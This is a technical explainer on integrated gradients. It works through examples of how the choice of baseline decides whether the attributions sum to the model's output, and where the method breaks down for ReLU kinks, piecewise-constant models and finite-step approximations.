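# Integrated gradients and conservation: when the attributions sum to the model's output, and how the baseline decides it

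## How integrated gradients divides a prediction among the inputs

Integrated gradients explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input a number, its attribution, that stands for the input's contribution to the output. The user picks a second set of inputs for comparison, called the baseline, and the method adds up the model's gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual inputs. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced and named the method in *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), and their *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) set out the version now in use. It works on nearly any neural network because it requires only the model's gradient. The baseline determines whether the attributions can be read, as they often are, as shares of the model's output.

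### Attributions and gradients

Here, a model is a function F that takes a list of numbers x = (x1, …, xn) and returns one number. It might take the pixels of a photograph and return a score for the label "camera", or take a customer's credit record and return an insurance premium. Attributing the prediction means saying how much of that number came from each input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, distinguishes this task from explanation in general, which can also take the form of a rule or a similar example. It also distinguishes attribution from causal effect, which is how the prediction would change if somebody intervened on a feature.

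A linear model's prediction is easy to divide among its inputs. Suppose a linear model predicts the price of a flat as 2,000 per square metre plus 10,000 per room. A flat of 50 square metres with three rooms comes to 130,000, of which 100,000 is due to the area and 30,000 to the rooms. Each contribution is the input's coefficient times its value, which is the natural way to divide the price.

The gradient extends the idea of a coefficient to nonlinear models. The gradient of F at a point is the list of its slopes there, one per input. The slope for x1, written ∂F/∂x1, is the rate at which F changes as x1 increases slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. In the flat-pricing model, the slopes are 2,000 and 10,000 for every flat. A neural network is nonlinear, so its slopes differ from point to point, and it matters a great deal where we measure them.

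### Why the gradient at the input is not enough

The natural place to read the slopes is the input itself. A function of one variable is enough to show what goes wrong, and Sundararajan and colleagues use this one:

F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, returns its argument if that is positive and zero otherwise. So F(x) equals x when x is below 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2, the output is 1 and the slope is 0, so multiplying the slope by the input value gives 0 × 2 = 0. This calculation gives x no credit for the output, even though x is the only input and F would be 0 if x were 0.

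This flattening is called saturation, and it happens in real networks. In the 2016 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues examined a 22-layer classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. It labeled one photograph "reflex camera" with a score of 0.9938 out of 1. The pixels with the largest gradients lay mostly to the left of the camera and above it. When the researchers blacked out those regions, the label stayed the same and the score rose slightly, to 0.9966, so those pixels were not necessary for the prediction.

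To check that the result from one photograph was not a fluke, the researchers scaled the brightness of thirty random images from zero to full and tracked the score of the winning class. The curve flattened for all thirty, and for most of them by about a fifth of full brightness. The raw scores flattened as well, before the final step that squeezes them into the range from 0 to 1, so that step cannot be the whole cause. The researchers guessed that a network's gradients for important features approach zero once it has learned those features well. If so, the gradient at the input is least informative when the prediction is confident.

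The attributions can also add up to more than the change in the output. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, imagine a firm that buys a good abroad and spends amount × price × exchange rate. The amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5. Multiplying each change by the slope at the final values attributes 18 to the amount, 82.5 to the price and 30 to the exchange rate. These sum to 130.5, although spending rose by only 86.

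### The formula

Both failures come from reading the slope at a single point. Integrated gradients takes the average slope over a whole journey. For an input x and a baseline x', the attribution of input number i is

(xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x' + α(x − x'))/∂xᵢ dα

The first factor, xᵢ − x'ᵢ, is the difference between input i and its baseline value, so an input that has the same value in x and x' gets an attribution of zero, however much the model's output depends on it.

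The second factor is the average slope of F with respect to input i along the straight path x' + α(x − x'), which runs from the baseline at α = 0 to the actual input at α = 1. The integral from 0 to 1 computes this average, and software approximates it with a sum over a finite number of points. An attribution is therefore a distance times an average slope, so it has the same units as the output, such as dollars if F is a premium in dollars.

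For the saturated function with baseline 0, the path runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average slope is 1/2. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole output.

The formula does not specify a baseline, so the user has to choose one. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that a baseline is needed because people assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. The baseline represents the absence of the cause. For pictures, they suggest a black image.

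The straight line is also a choice, since the gradients could be integrated along any smooth curve from x' to x on which no input doubles back. Attribution methods that use such curves are called path methods, and different curves generally give different attributions. The 2017 paper's argument for the straight line is based on symmetry. If two inputs are interchangeable in F and have equal values in both x and x', they should receive equal attributions, and the straight line is the only single path that guarantees this for every function.

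### A worked example

Take F(x) = x1·x2, with the input (2, 3) and the baseline (0, 0). The output is 6. The slope with respect to x1 is x2, and the slope with respect to x2 is x1.

On the straight path the point at stage α is (2α, 3α).

- For x1 the slope along the path is 3α, which climbs from 0 to 3 and averages 3/2. The distance is 2, so the attribution is 2 × 3/2 = 3.
- For x2 the slope is 2α, which averages 1. The distance is 3, so the attribution is 3 × 1 = 3.

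The two attributions add up to 6, and they are equal even though the inputs are 2 and 3. Along this path, both inputs are always at the same fraction of their final values, so each accounts for half of every increase in their product.

The same product shows how much hangs on where one reads the slope.

| Where the slope comes from | x1 | x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
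| The input (2, 3) | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Average along the straight path | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Both slopes are zero at the baseline, so neither factor gets credit there. The slopes at the input give each factor credit for the entire product, so the attributions sum to twice the output.

### Where the method came from

The idea of splitting a classifier's output among the input pixels is slightly older than integrated gradients. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) describes a method that starts with the network's output score and redistributes it backward, layer by layer. The method divides each neuron's share among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each one sent forward, so the total stays the same from the output to the pixels.

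The same paper also discusses the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a chosen point by its slopes at that point. The point should be a root, an input where F is zero, because the classifiers studied there report an object as present when the score is above zero and absent when it is below, so a score of exactly zero marks the greatest uncertainty. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, illustrate this with a photograph of a building. The root is the same photograph with the building blurred out, and each pixel's contribution is its slope at the root times its difference from the root. The approximation can leave out part of the function's value, and for x1·x2 with the root (0, 0) it leaves out all of it, as the top row of the table shows. Montavon and colleagues get round this by applying the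 expansion to one neuron at a time.

Sundararajan and colleagues objected to relevance propagation for a different reason. Its rules can give different attributions for two networks that return the same output for every input but are wired differently. Integrated gradients gives the same attributions for both networks because gradients depend only on the function a network computes.

The formula came from economics. In the 1970s a university (Cornell, according to Samet, Tauman and Zang, 1984) had a similar problem in dividing the cost of bulk telephone service among many small users. *Internal Telephone Billing Rates* (Billera, Heath and Raanan, 1978) says the rates had to be "fair" and cover all costs. The solution drew on a theory by the game theorists Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and *The Aumann-Shapley prices* (1988), a survey of the economics that followed, counts the telephone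 rates as the theory's first application. An Aumann-Shapley price is the average extra cost of one more unit of a service as everybody's demand grows in proportion from zero to its actual level. Multiplying this price by the number of units a user consumed gives the integrated gradients formula, with cost in place of F and a baseline of zero demand.

Sun and Sundararajan extended the idea from dividing a cost to dividing a change. Cost sharing starts from zero demand, whereas the purchasing firm in their example starts from last quarter's figures. They also dropped the assumption that F never decreases, so an attribution, unlike a share of a phone bill, can sensibly be negative.

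### Uses in 2026

Integrated gradients is now in common use. Google Cloud's *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI* documents it as part of a commercial product, and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls it a standard tool for finding which tokens (words or pieces of words) a language model's output depends on. *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (2026) applies it to clinical predictions from patients' records. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) applies it to models of the Earth system, with the long-run average climate as the baseline.

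The benefit of averaging gradients along the path varies in practice. Grundy (2026), in *Prediction-to-Pathway Tracing*, trained a classifier to distinguish 33 types of tumour using the activity of 60,660 genes, then replaced the ten genes that each method ranked highest. The classifier's margin fell by 29.3 logits (raw scores before conversion to probabilities) with the ranking from integrated gradients, and by less than 1 with the ranking from the plain gradient. Ranking genes by the gradient at the input times the input value, which needs no path, produced a drop of 28.6, so nearly all of the improvement over the plain gradient on this classifier came from multiplying by the input.

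Integrated gradients can also be applied inside language models, with internal quantities such as the activations of single neurons as the "inputs". *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most work on tracing circuits, the small sets of components behind a given behaviour, relies on this method. In one of the paper's experiments, Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, is given "The parents" and should favour "are" over "is" as the next word. The baseline for each neuron is its activation when the text is "The parent". The method moves each neuron's activation from its baseline separately, holding the others fixed, so the scores can rank neurons but need not add up to any common total. A newer method called RelP, which replaces the model's nonlinear parts with linear ones, did better than integrated gradients in almost all settings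 and needed one backward pass through the network instead of ten. The learned method in the later *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) did better still, beating every other method tested on a public benchmark for locating circuits, including a tuned version of integrated gradients.

Hidden layers have no obvious baseline like the black image used for image inputs. *Interpretability*, a post by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, recommends integrated gradients for use between hidden layers but acknowledges having no principled way to choose the baseline. A calculation in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) shows why the choice matters for the total. It divides up a single attention weight, the share of a model's attention that one position in the text gives to another. The path starts with all the raw attention scores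 at zero. Equal raw scores mean equal attention, so with four positions to choose from, the weight at the start is already 1/4.

In both functions above, F was zero at the baseline, so the attributions added up to the output. When F is not zero at the baseline, they add up to the output minus the value of F at the baseline.

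## Completeness and conservation are two different sums

Attributions from a complete method add up to the change in output between the baseline and the input, F(x) − F(x'), while those from a conservative method add up to the output itself, F(x). Papers often treat completeness and conservation as one property. For a smooth function, integrated gradients is always complete, but it is conservative only when the baseline is a root, meaning F(x') = 0.

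### The two definitions

Let Rᵢ be the attribution of input number i. A method is complete for a baseline x' if, for every function F and every input x,

R₁ + … + Rₙ = F(x) − F(x')

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, state the property in this form, which they take from Sundararajan and colleagues.

Conservation comes from the literature on relevance propagation. Montavon and colleagues define it for heatmaps, which display the attributions of an image's pixels as a picture. A heatmap is conservative if, for every input x,

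R₁ + … + Rₙ = F(x)

Their F is never negative and measures how much of some object the image contains, for example as a probability or a count. An output of zero means the object is absent, so it makes sense to distribute the whole output among the pixels.

Conservation allows positive and negative attributions to cancel. For F(x) = x1 − x2 at the input (2, 2), with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives attributions of 2 and −2, which add up to the output of zero. Montavon and colleagues wanted a blank heatmap when there is nothing to detect, so they also required that no attribution be negative.

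The conservation equation contains no baseline, and Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that no reasonable method can satisfy it for every function. If a function always returns 7, none of its inputs affects the output, so a method that gives zero to irrelevant inputs must give zero to all of them. The attributions then sum to 0, not 7. Completeness still holds, because the output is also 7 at the baseline and the difference is zero. A method can therefore be complete for every function, but whether it is conservative depends on the function.

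### Why the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x')

Suppose that F has continuous slopes along the straight path from x' to x. Let g(α) be the output at stage α of the path:

g(α) = F(x' + α(x − x'))

The path starts at the baseline, so g(0) = F(x'), and it ends at the input, so g(1) = F(x).

As α increases, input i moves at the constant speed xᵢ − x'ᵢ. By the chain rule, the output changes at a rate equal to each input's speed times the slope of F for that input, summed over the inputs:

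g'(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∂F(x' + α(x − x'))/∂xᵢ

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 turns the left side into g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x'). On the right side, each term becomes (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) times the average slope for input i, which is the integrated gradients formula. So the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x').

This is the gradient theorem of vector calculus, applied to a straight line. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, give a rigorous proof for deep networks, which takes more care because functions such as ReLU have kinks.

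The condition for conservation takes one more line:

ΣᵢRᵢ = F(x) − F(x'), which equals F(x) if and only if F(x') = 0.

The input x does not appear in this condition, so a single baseline that is a root makes integrated gradients conservative for every input. If the baseline is not a root, the sum of the attributions differs from every output by the same amount, the residual F(x'). For example, if a black image used as the baseline scores 0.02, the attributions leave out 2% of the output for a photograph that scores 1 and 20% for one that scores 0.1. A user who picks a new baseline for each input has to find a root every time for conservation to hold.

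Completeness can also be seen as conservation for the function F(x) − F(x'), with the baseline x' held fixed. Subtracting the constant F(x') from F doesn't change its gradients, so the attributions stay the same. The new function is zero at x', so integrated gradients is always conservative for it.

### A baseline that is not a root

For F(x) = x1·x2 at the input (2, 3), the baseline (0, 0) gave attributions of 3 and 3, which add up to the output of 6. With the baseline (1, 1), where F is 1, the point at stage α is (1 + α, 1 + 2α).

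- The slope for x1 is x2, which climbs from 1 to 3 and averages 2. The distance is 1, so the attribution is 1 × 2 = 2.
- The slope for x2 is x1, which climbs from 1 to 2 and averages 3/2. The distance is 2, so the attribution is 2 × 3/2 = 3.

The attributions add up to 5. The output is 6, and the residual is 1.

It helps to picture F as the area of a rectangle that is x1 wide and x2 tall. At the baseline, the rectangle is a square with an area of 1. By the end of the path, it is 2 wide and 3 tall. The final area of 6 has four parts:

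- the original square, with an area of 1
- a strip with an area of 1, which comes from widening the square
- a strip with an area of 2, which comes from making the square taller
- a corner piece with an area of 2, which exists only because both sides grew

Integrated gradients gives each input its own strip and half of the corner, so x1 gets 1 + 1 = 2 and x2 gets 2 + 1 = 3. Neither gets any of the original square, because it was there before either input changed.

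### The other meaning of "conservative"

In vector calculus, a vector field is conservative if its integral along a curve depends only on the curve's endpoints. Every gradient has this property, whether or not the function is zero at the starting point.

The two meanings are easy to confuse because both come up in discussions of integrated gradients. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) presents a path method that adapts its path to reduce noise, and derives the method's completeness from integrating along a path "in a conservative vector field". The derivation is correct and gives a total of F(x) − F(x'). The gradient of x1·x2 is a conservative field, but with the baseline (1, 1) the attributions add up to 5 instead of 6, so they are not conservative in Montavon's sense.

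The endpoints fix the total and leave the individual attributions open. Here are four routes from (1, 1) to (2, 3) for the same function:

| Path | x1 | x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Raise x1 first, then x2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Raise x2 first, then x1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Raise x1 to 4, raise x2 to 3, lower x1 to 2 | −3 | 8 | 5 |

In the second row, x1 moves while x2 is still at 1, so x1 gets only its own strip. The corner appears while x2 is moving, so x2 gets all of it. In the third row, the corner goes to x1.

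In the last row, x1 rises past its final value and then comes back down. Its attribution increases by 3 on the way up, while x2 is 1, and decreases by 6 on the way down, while x2 is 3. The result is negative even though raising x1 increases the product everywhere along this path. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that paths that double back still satisfy completeness, so the definition of path methods has to exclude them separately to rule out results like this.

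The attributions depend on the path because the gradient theorem applies to the gradient as a whole. The attribution of x1 adds up only the slope for x1, and a single component of a gradient is generally not a conservative field. That component is conservative if the slope for x1 does not depend on the other inputs, which is why every path gives the same attributions in the linear flat-pricing model. In x1·x2, the slope for x1 is x2, so the attribution of x1 depends on how large x2 is while x1 changes.

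### Taylor expansion at a root

Starting from a root is not enough to make every method conservative. The first-order Taylor expansion used by Montavon and colleagues also starts from a root:

F(x) = F(x') + Σᵢ (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∂F(x')/∂xᵢ + ε

The terms in the sum are the attributions, and ε is everything a straight-line approximation misses. Choosing a root for x' makes F(x') zero, but ε remains. Montavon and colleagues acknowledge that this is why their attributions are not conservative for general functions. They leave ε out because most of its terms involve several pixels at once and are hard to assign to individual pixels.

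In the rectangle, ε is the area of the corner. At (1, 1), both slopes are 1, so the Taylor attributions are 1 and 2, the areas of the two strips, which add up to 3. The rest of the rectangle's area, also 3, is the original square (1) plus the corner (2).

Moving the expansion point to the root (0, 0) removes the original square, but it also removes the strips. A rectangle with no width gains no area when it gets taller, so the corner is now the entire area of 6. The Taylor attributions are therefore 0 and 0, whereas integrated gradients splits the corner equally between the two inputs, and its attributions sum to 6.

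Suppose F is a polynomial in u = x1 − x'1 and v = x2 − x'2, the differences between the inputs and the baseline. Integrating the slopes shows that integrated gradients divides each term between the inputs in proportion to their powers. It splits u·v equally, and it gives two thirds of u²·v to x1 and one third to x2. The constant term is F(x'), the residual. It contains neither u nor v, so neither input gets a share of it.

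We can also think of integrated gradients as many small Taylor expansions in a row. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, describe computing it by dividing the path into short steps, multiplying each step by the slopes at its starting point, and adding up the results. For x1·x2 on the path from (0, 0) to (2, 3), one step is the ordinary Taylor expansion and gives 0. Two steps give 3, ten give 5.4 and a hundred give 5.94. The total approaches 6 because the piece of ε each step leaves out shrinks faster than the number of steps grows.

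Attributions can therefore fail to sum to the output for two reasons. The output at the starting point may be nonzero, and the function may be curved along the path to the input. Taylor expansion at a root fixes only the first problem, because the output at a root is zero. Integrated gradients from an arbitrary baseline fixes only the second, because it integrates the gradient along the path.

### How papers state the sum

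Papers don't use the names consistently enough to show which total they mean. Sundararajan and colleagues state the sum as F(x) − F(x') and call it completeness. They also recommend checking that the baseline's score is near zero, so that the attributions can be interpreted as distributing the output itself, without reference to the baseline. They say most deep networks have such a baseline, such as the black image for image models. A near-zero score gives approximate conservation, with an error of exactly F(x'). In their view, the total matters most when people use the score as a number, as with an insurance premium, and less when they only want the top label.

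Samek and colleagues start the path at a root, write the sum as f(x), and call the result a "complete" explanation. The equation is correct when the path starts at a root, and it is what Montavon and colleagues call conservation. But that condition appears only in the words "root point", so anyone who uses the equation with a baseline that scores 0.1 will be wrong by 0.1.

By contrast, *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) treats conservation, completeness and efficiency as names for one property. It writes the sum of the attributions as f(x) − f(x̃), where x̃ is the reference point, and calls this the "conservation property" of integrated gradients.

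Their own method needs the stricter equation. They divide a network's output first among groups of neurons in a hidden layer and then, within each group, among the pixels. Both integrations start from zero. To recover the full output, they assume that zero is a root at each step, meaning that the first part of the network turns an all-zero image into all-zero activations and the second part turns all-zero activations into an output of zero. If the second assumption fails, the first division misses part of the output. If the first fails, some of the output assigned to a group of neurons may not be passed on to the pixels.

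A loose description in words can also hide the difference. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) gives the correct equation, with f(x) minus the baseline's output, but explains it as a requirement that the attributions reflect the "sign and the magnitude" of the prediction. The attributions don't have to reflect either. For x1·x2 at (2, 3) with the baseline (3, 3), only x1 changes. It falls by 1 while x2 stays at 3, so its attribution is −3. The total is also −3, although the output is 6, because the baseline's output is 9.

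The same paper covers baselines drawn at random. The attributions then add up to f(x) minus the average output over the baselines, so conservation requires that average to be zero. The individual baselines need not be roots, since outputs of 1 and −1 would cancel.

*Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) checks numerical accuracy by reporting a "completeness delta" for each example. The delta is the sum of the attributions minus (F(x) − F(b)), where b is the baseline, and it measures the error from approximating integrals and derivatives numerically. For x1·x2 with the baseline (1, 1), the exact attributions have a delta of 0, but their sum is 1 less than the output. A small delta shows that the software computed the attributions accurately, but users who want conservation also have to check that F(b) is 0.

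### Why the difference did not arise in cost sharing

In the economic theory behind integrated gradients, the two sums are equal by assumption. The baseline is zero demand, which costs nothing to meet, so F(0) = 0. Haimanko (2001), in *Cost sharing*, includes this in the definition of a cost problem. The charges then have to add up to the whole cost of what the users demand, which is both F(x) − F(0) and F(x).

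*Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* (Friedman, 2004) proves that, in this setting, additive cost-sharing methods are sums of path methods. Sundararajan and colleagues applied this theorem to neural networks, reasoning that cost sharing is the attribution problem with the baseline fixed at zero. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that the theorem also assumes F(0) = 0, a smooth cost function, and a cost that never falls as demand rises. A neural network need not meet any of these conditions. Subtracting F(x'), the output at the baseline, from the function restores the first. There is no similar fix for the assumption that F never decreases, and this matters for claims that only path methods satisfy certain axioms.

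Economists did know that real firms have fixed costs, which they pay even when they produce nothing. Mirman, Samet and Tauman (1983), in *An Axiomatic Approach to the Allocation of a Fixed Cost Through Prices*, argue that these costs usually disappear in the long run, when a firm can choose its technology to suit its output. In their example, a firm that makes two goods can choose between a technology that costs 3x1 + 2x2 and one that costs x1 + x2 + 9, which has lower running costs but a fixed cost of 9. To make six of each good, the firm picks the second technology and pays 21.

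The Aumann-Shapley formula charges each good 6 if we apply it to the second technology alone. The total is 12, which leaves out the fixed cost of 9. Mirman and colleagues instead apply the formula to the cost of the cheaper technology at each level of output. Along the path from zero to six of each good, the first technology is cheaper for the first half and the second is cheaper after that. The average marginal costs are 2 and 1.5, so the charges are 12 and 9, which cover the full 21. The two cost functions agree at the actual output but differ far from it, and only the one based on the cheaper technology is zero at zero demand.

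This solution is not always available, because some fixed costs remain even in the long run. Mirman and colleagues show that the usual axioms then contradict each other. Suppose the cost is x1 + x2 + C and the firm makes one unit of each good. The goods affect the cost in the same way, so they should have the same price, 1 + C/2. But another axiom lets us split the cost into two parts, x1 and x2 + C, price each part separately and add the results. The price of the first good is then 1 and the price of the second is 1 + C.

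Mirman and colleagues resolve the contradiction by weakening the axiom about splitting the cost. Integrated gradients resolves it by leaving C unattributed. With a baseline of zero, it gives each good 1 however we split the function, so it treats the goods equally and adds up consistently, but the attributions total only 2. Completeness permits this because it requires the attributions to sum only to the change from the baseline, whereas the economists required the prices to cover the whole cost.

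## When the attributions add up exactly

The proof that the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x') assumed that F has continuous slopes along the path. ReLU networks don't meet this assumption, because the slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. The attributions still add up to the right total despite these kinks, but the way the total is divided among the inputs can become unreliable. If the output itself jumps, the attributions no longer add up, so the usual formula fails for decision trees. Software adds a further error because it approximates the integral using slopes at a finite number of points.

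### Conditions on the function and the path

Sundararajan and colleagues require the function F to be differentiable almost everywhere. They specify in a footnote that F must be continuous and that the points where its slopes are discontinuous must form a set of measure zero, meaning a set with no length, area or volume. Networks of ReLUs, sigmoids and pooling layers meet both requirements.

Lerma and Lucas point out that these requirements are too weak to guarantee completeness. Their counterexample is Cantor's staircase, a function of one variable that rises continuously from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1. It equals 1/2 on the middle third of the interval, 1/4 and 3/4 on the middle thirds of the two remaining pieces, and so on. The lengths of these flat stretches add up to 1/3 + 2/9 + 4/27 + … = 1, so the function rises only on the leftover points, which have total length 0. Its slope is therefore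 zero almost everywhere, and integrated gradients gives x an attribution of 0, although the output rises by 1.

The staircase can do this because nothing limits how steep it gets. After n rounds of construction, each remaining piece is 1/3ⁿ long and climbs by 1/2ⁿ, so its average slope is (3/2)ⁿ. Lerma and Lucas exclude such functions by requiring F to be Lipschitz, which means that some constant K satisfies

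|F(a) − F(b)| ≤ K × (distance from a to b)

for all points a and b in a region around the path. A ReLU network is Lipschitz because each layer can stretch distances only by a limited factor.

By a result called Rademacher's theorem, a Lipschitz function is differentiable almost everywhere in its region. But a line in a plane has no area, so the whole path could lie among the exceptional points. Lerma and Lucas therefore add a condition on the path itself. Their theorem is as follows:

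Let F be Lipschitz on an open region, and let γ be a smooth path in that region, with γ(0) = x' and γ(1) = x. If F is differentiable at γ(t) for almost every t between 0 and 1, then the attributions along γ add up to F(x) − F(x').

The proof has three steps.

1. A smooth path has a limited speed, so the output along the path, g(t) = F(γ(t)), is also Lipschitz.
2. A Lipschitz function of one variable is absolutely continuous, a stronger kind of continuity that the staircase lacks. Such a function equals the integral of its own derivative, so g(1) − g(0) = ∫₀¹ g'(t) dt.
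3. Wherever F is differentiable on the path, the chain rule splits g'(t) into one term per input. This covers almost every t, and the remaining instants add nothing to the integral. Integrating the terms separately gives the attributions.

The first two steps determine the total and use only the Lipschitz condition. The condition on the path matters in the third step, which divides the total among the inputs.

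Lundstrom and colleagues need a similar condition. They study networks whose layers combine the max function with analytic functions, smooth functions such as tanh that match their own Taylor series near every point. They prove that the non-smooth points of such a network form a boundary of measure zero. To extend their results on path methods to these networks, they still have to assume that almost none of the paths involved stay on that boundary for any stretch of time.

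### Paths that run along a kink

For max(x, y), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the path follows the diagonal x = y. At every point on it, raising x slightly raises the maximum by the same amount, but lowering x leaves the maximum unchanged because y stays the same. The partial derivative with respect to x therefore does not exist, and neither does the one for y. The output rises from 0 to 1 along the path, but there is no gradient anywhere on it with which to divide the increase between x and y.

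Nearby inputs don't determine how to split the output of max(x, y) at (1, 1), because their attributions differ sharply. With a baseline of (0, 0), x gets the whole output of 1.01 at (1.01, 1), since it is the larger input everywhere on the path after the baseline, while y gets the whole output at (1, 1.01). Lundstrom and colleagues prove that when a model uses ReLU or max, integrated gradients may fail to be Lipschitz in the input, so a tiny change in the input can cause a large change in the attributions.

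Ties like this can easily occur in images. If a patch of a photograph has uniform brightness and the baseline is black, all the pixels in the patch stay equal as they brighten. A layer that takes the largest value in the patch then has a tie at every point along the path.

Software still returns numbers in such cases because it assigns a slope by convention, usually 0 for ReLU at zero. Suppose a network computes max(x, y) as y + ReLU(x − y). On the diagonal, where x = y, the software computes a slope of 0 for x and 1 for y, so y gets all the attribution. If the network computes the same function as x + ReLU(y − x), x gets all of it instead. Integrated gradients is supposed to give the same attributions for any two networks that compute the same function, but that guarantee relies on a gradient that doesn't exist here.

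The convention can also give wrong attributions for a function that has no kink at all. Take F(x, y) = x, written in code as

y + ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(y − x)

The function y + ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(y − x) always equals x. If x is larger, it reduces to y + (x − y), and if y is larger, it reduces to y − (y − x). For the baseline (0, 0) and the input (2, 2), the correct attributions are therefore 2 for x and 0 for y, since y has no effect on the output. But both ReLUs receive zero all along the straight path between these points, and the software uses a gradient of 0 for a ReLU at zero. Only the first term, y, contributes to the gradient, so the software attributes 0 to x and 2 to y.

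The total is 2, as it should be. If the software set the slope of ReLU at zero to some other value s, the attributions would be 4s for x and 2 − 4s for y. These still sum to 2, but they are correct only when s = 1/2.

This convention doesn't affect the total for a ReLU network. If a ReLU's input stays at zero for part of the path, it isn't changing, so the ReLU adds nothing to the change in output, whatever slope the software assigns it. If the input only passes through zero, it is there for an instant, which doesn't affect the integral. Checking the total therefore can't reveal this kind of error, but moving the baseline slightly off the diagonal can. With the baseline (0.01, 0), x is larger than y until the end of the path, and the software correctly gives 1.99 to x and 0 to y.

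### Functions that jump

A function with a jump is not Lipschitz, since its output can change by a fixed amount over an arbitrarily short distance. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, use this function of two inputs:

- x1 + 3·x2 if neither input is above 1
- 3·x1 + x2 if both are above 1
- 0 otherwise

They use it to show that integrated gradients can rank the inputs differently at points where the same linear formula applies. Their points all lie on the diagonal, where the first two formulas agree at (1, 1) and the output never jumps. For example, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (2, 2), the attributions are 4 and 4, which add up to the output of 8.

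The attributions do not add up exactly away from the diagonal. On the first half of the path from (0, 0) to (2, 0.5), x1 is at most 1 and the slopes are 1 and 3. On the second half, x1 is above 1 but x2 is still below 1, so the output and both slopes are 0.

- For x1, the average slope is 1/2 and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1.
- For x2, the average slope is 3/2 and the distance is 0.5, so the attribution is 0.75.

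The attributions add up to 1.75, but the output is 0 at both ends of the path. The output climbs to 1.75 by the middle and then drops instantly to 0. The slopes on either side of the drop don't reflect it, so the attributions are not conservative even though the baseline is a root (F(x') = 0).

A decision tree's output changes only in such jumps. The tree sorts each case by yes-or-no questions and returns a fixed number for each group. Suppose a tree returns a price of 100,000 for every flat of up to 60 square metres and 150,000 for every larger flat. The slope is zero everywhere between a baseline of 40 square metres and a flat of 80, except at 60, where it doesn't exist. Integrated gradients therefore gives the area an attribution of 0, although the area accounts for the entire difference of 50,000. Popular tree-based models average many trees, which makes the jumps smaller and more numerous,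 but the slope between them is still zero.

Banks meet the same problem when they compare two runs of a loss forecast for US stress tests or accounting rules. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) notes that models which sort inputs into buckets have zero slope almost everywhere and an undefined slope at the bucket boundaries. Even where the slopes are well defined, intermediate points on the path may not describe any possible forecast if the two runs contain different loans or if managers made a yes-or-no decision between the runs.

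*Canonical Integrated Gradients* (Hentschel, 2026) refers to a repair for trees and other piecewise-constant models, which uses distributional derivatives to compute exact integrated gradients. A distributional derivative treats the slope at a jump as a spike with no width that integrates to the size of the jump. When the path crosses a threshold, the method attributes the jump to the input that crosses it. In the flat-pricing tree, the area input then gets the full 50,000.

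The same idea makes the attributions add up for Srinivas and Fleuret's function. On the way to (2, 0.5), x1 crosses its threshold and the output drops by 1.75. Assigning this drop to x1 changes its attribution from 1 to −0.75. The attribution of x2 stays at 0.75, so the total is 0, as completeness requires. The rule doesn't determine how to divide a change in output between two inputs that cross their thresholds at the same point. This happens on the path from (0, 0) to (2, 2) for a tree that returns 1 only when both inputs exceed 1.

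### Errors from a finite number of steps

To approximate the integral, Sundararajan and colleagues divide the path into m equal steps and take the slope at the end of each, which gives input i the attribution

(xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F(x' + (k/m)(x − x'))/∂xᵢ, with k running from 1 to m

For x1·x2, the slopes grow along the path from (0, 0) to (2, 3), so using the slope at the end of each step makes the total too large. It is 6.6 with 10 steps and 6.06 with 100, compared with the exact 6. Using the slope at the start of each step gives 5.4 and 5.94, which are too small by the same amounts.

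Slopes taken at the middle of each step give the exact attributions of 3 and 3, even with a single step. Both slopes change at a constant rate along this path, so the slope at the middle of a step equals the average slope over that step.

The two rules improve at different rates. With slopes from the ends of the steps, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/m. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) gives a bound on the total error:

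L × (length of the path)² / (2m)

Here L limits how much the gradient changes per unit of distance. For x1·x2, L is 1 and the squared length is 2² + 3² = 13, so the bound for 10 steps is 0.65, close to the actual error of 0.6.

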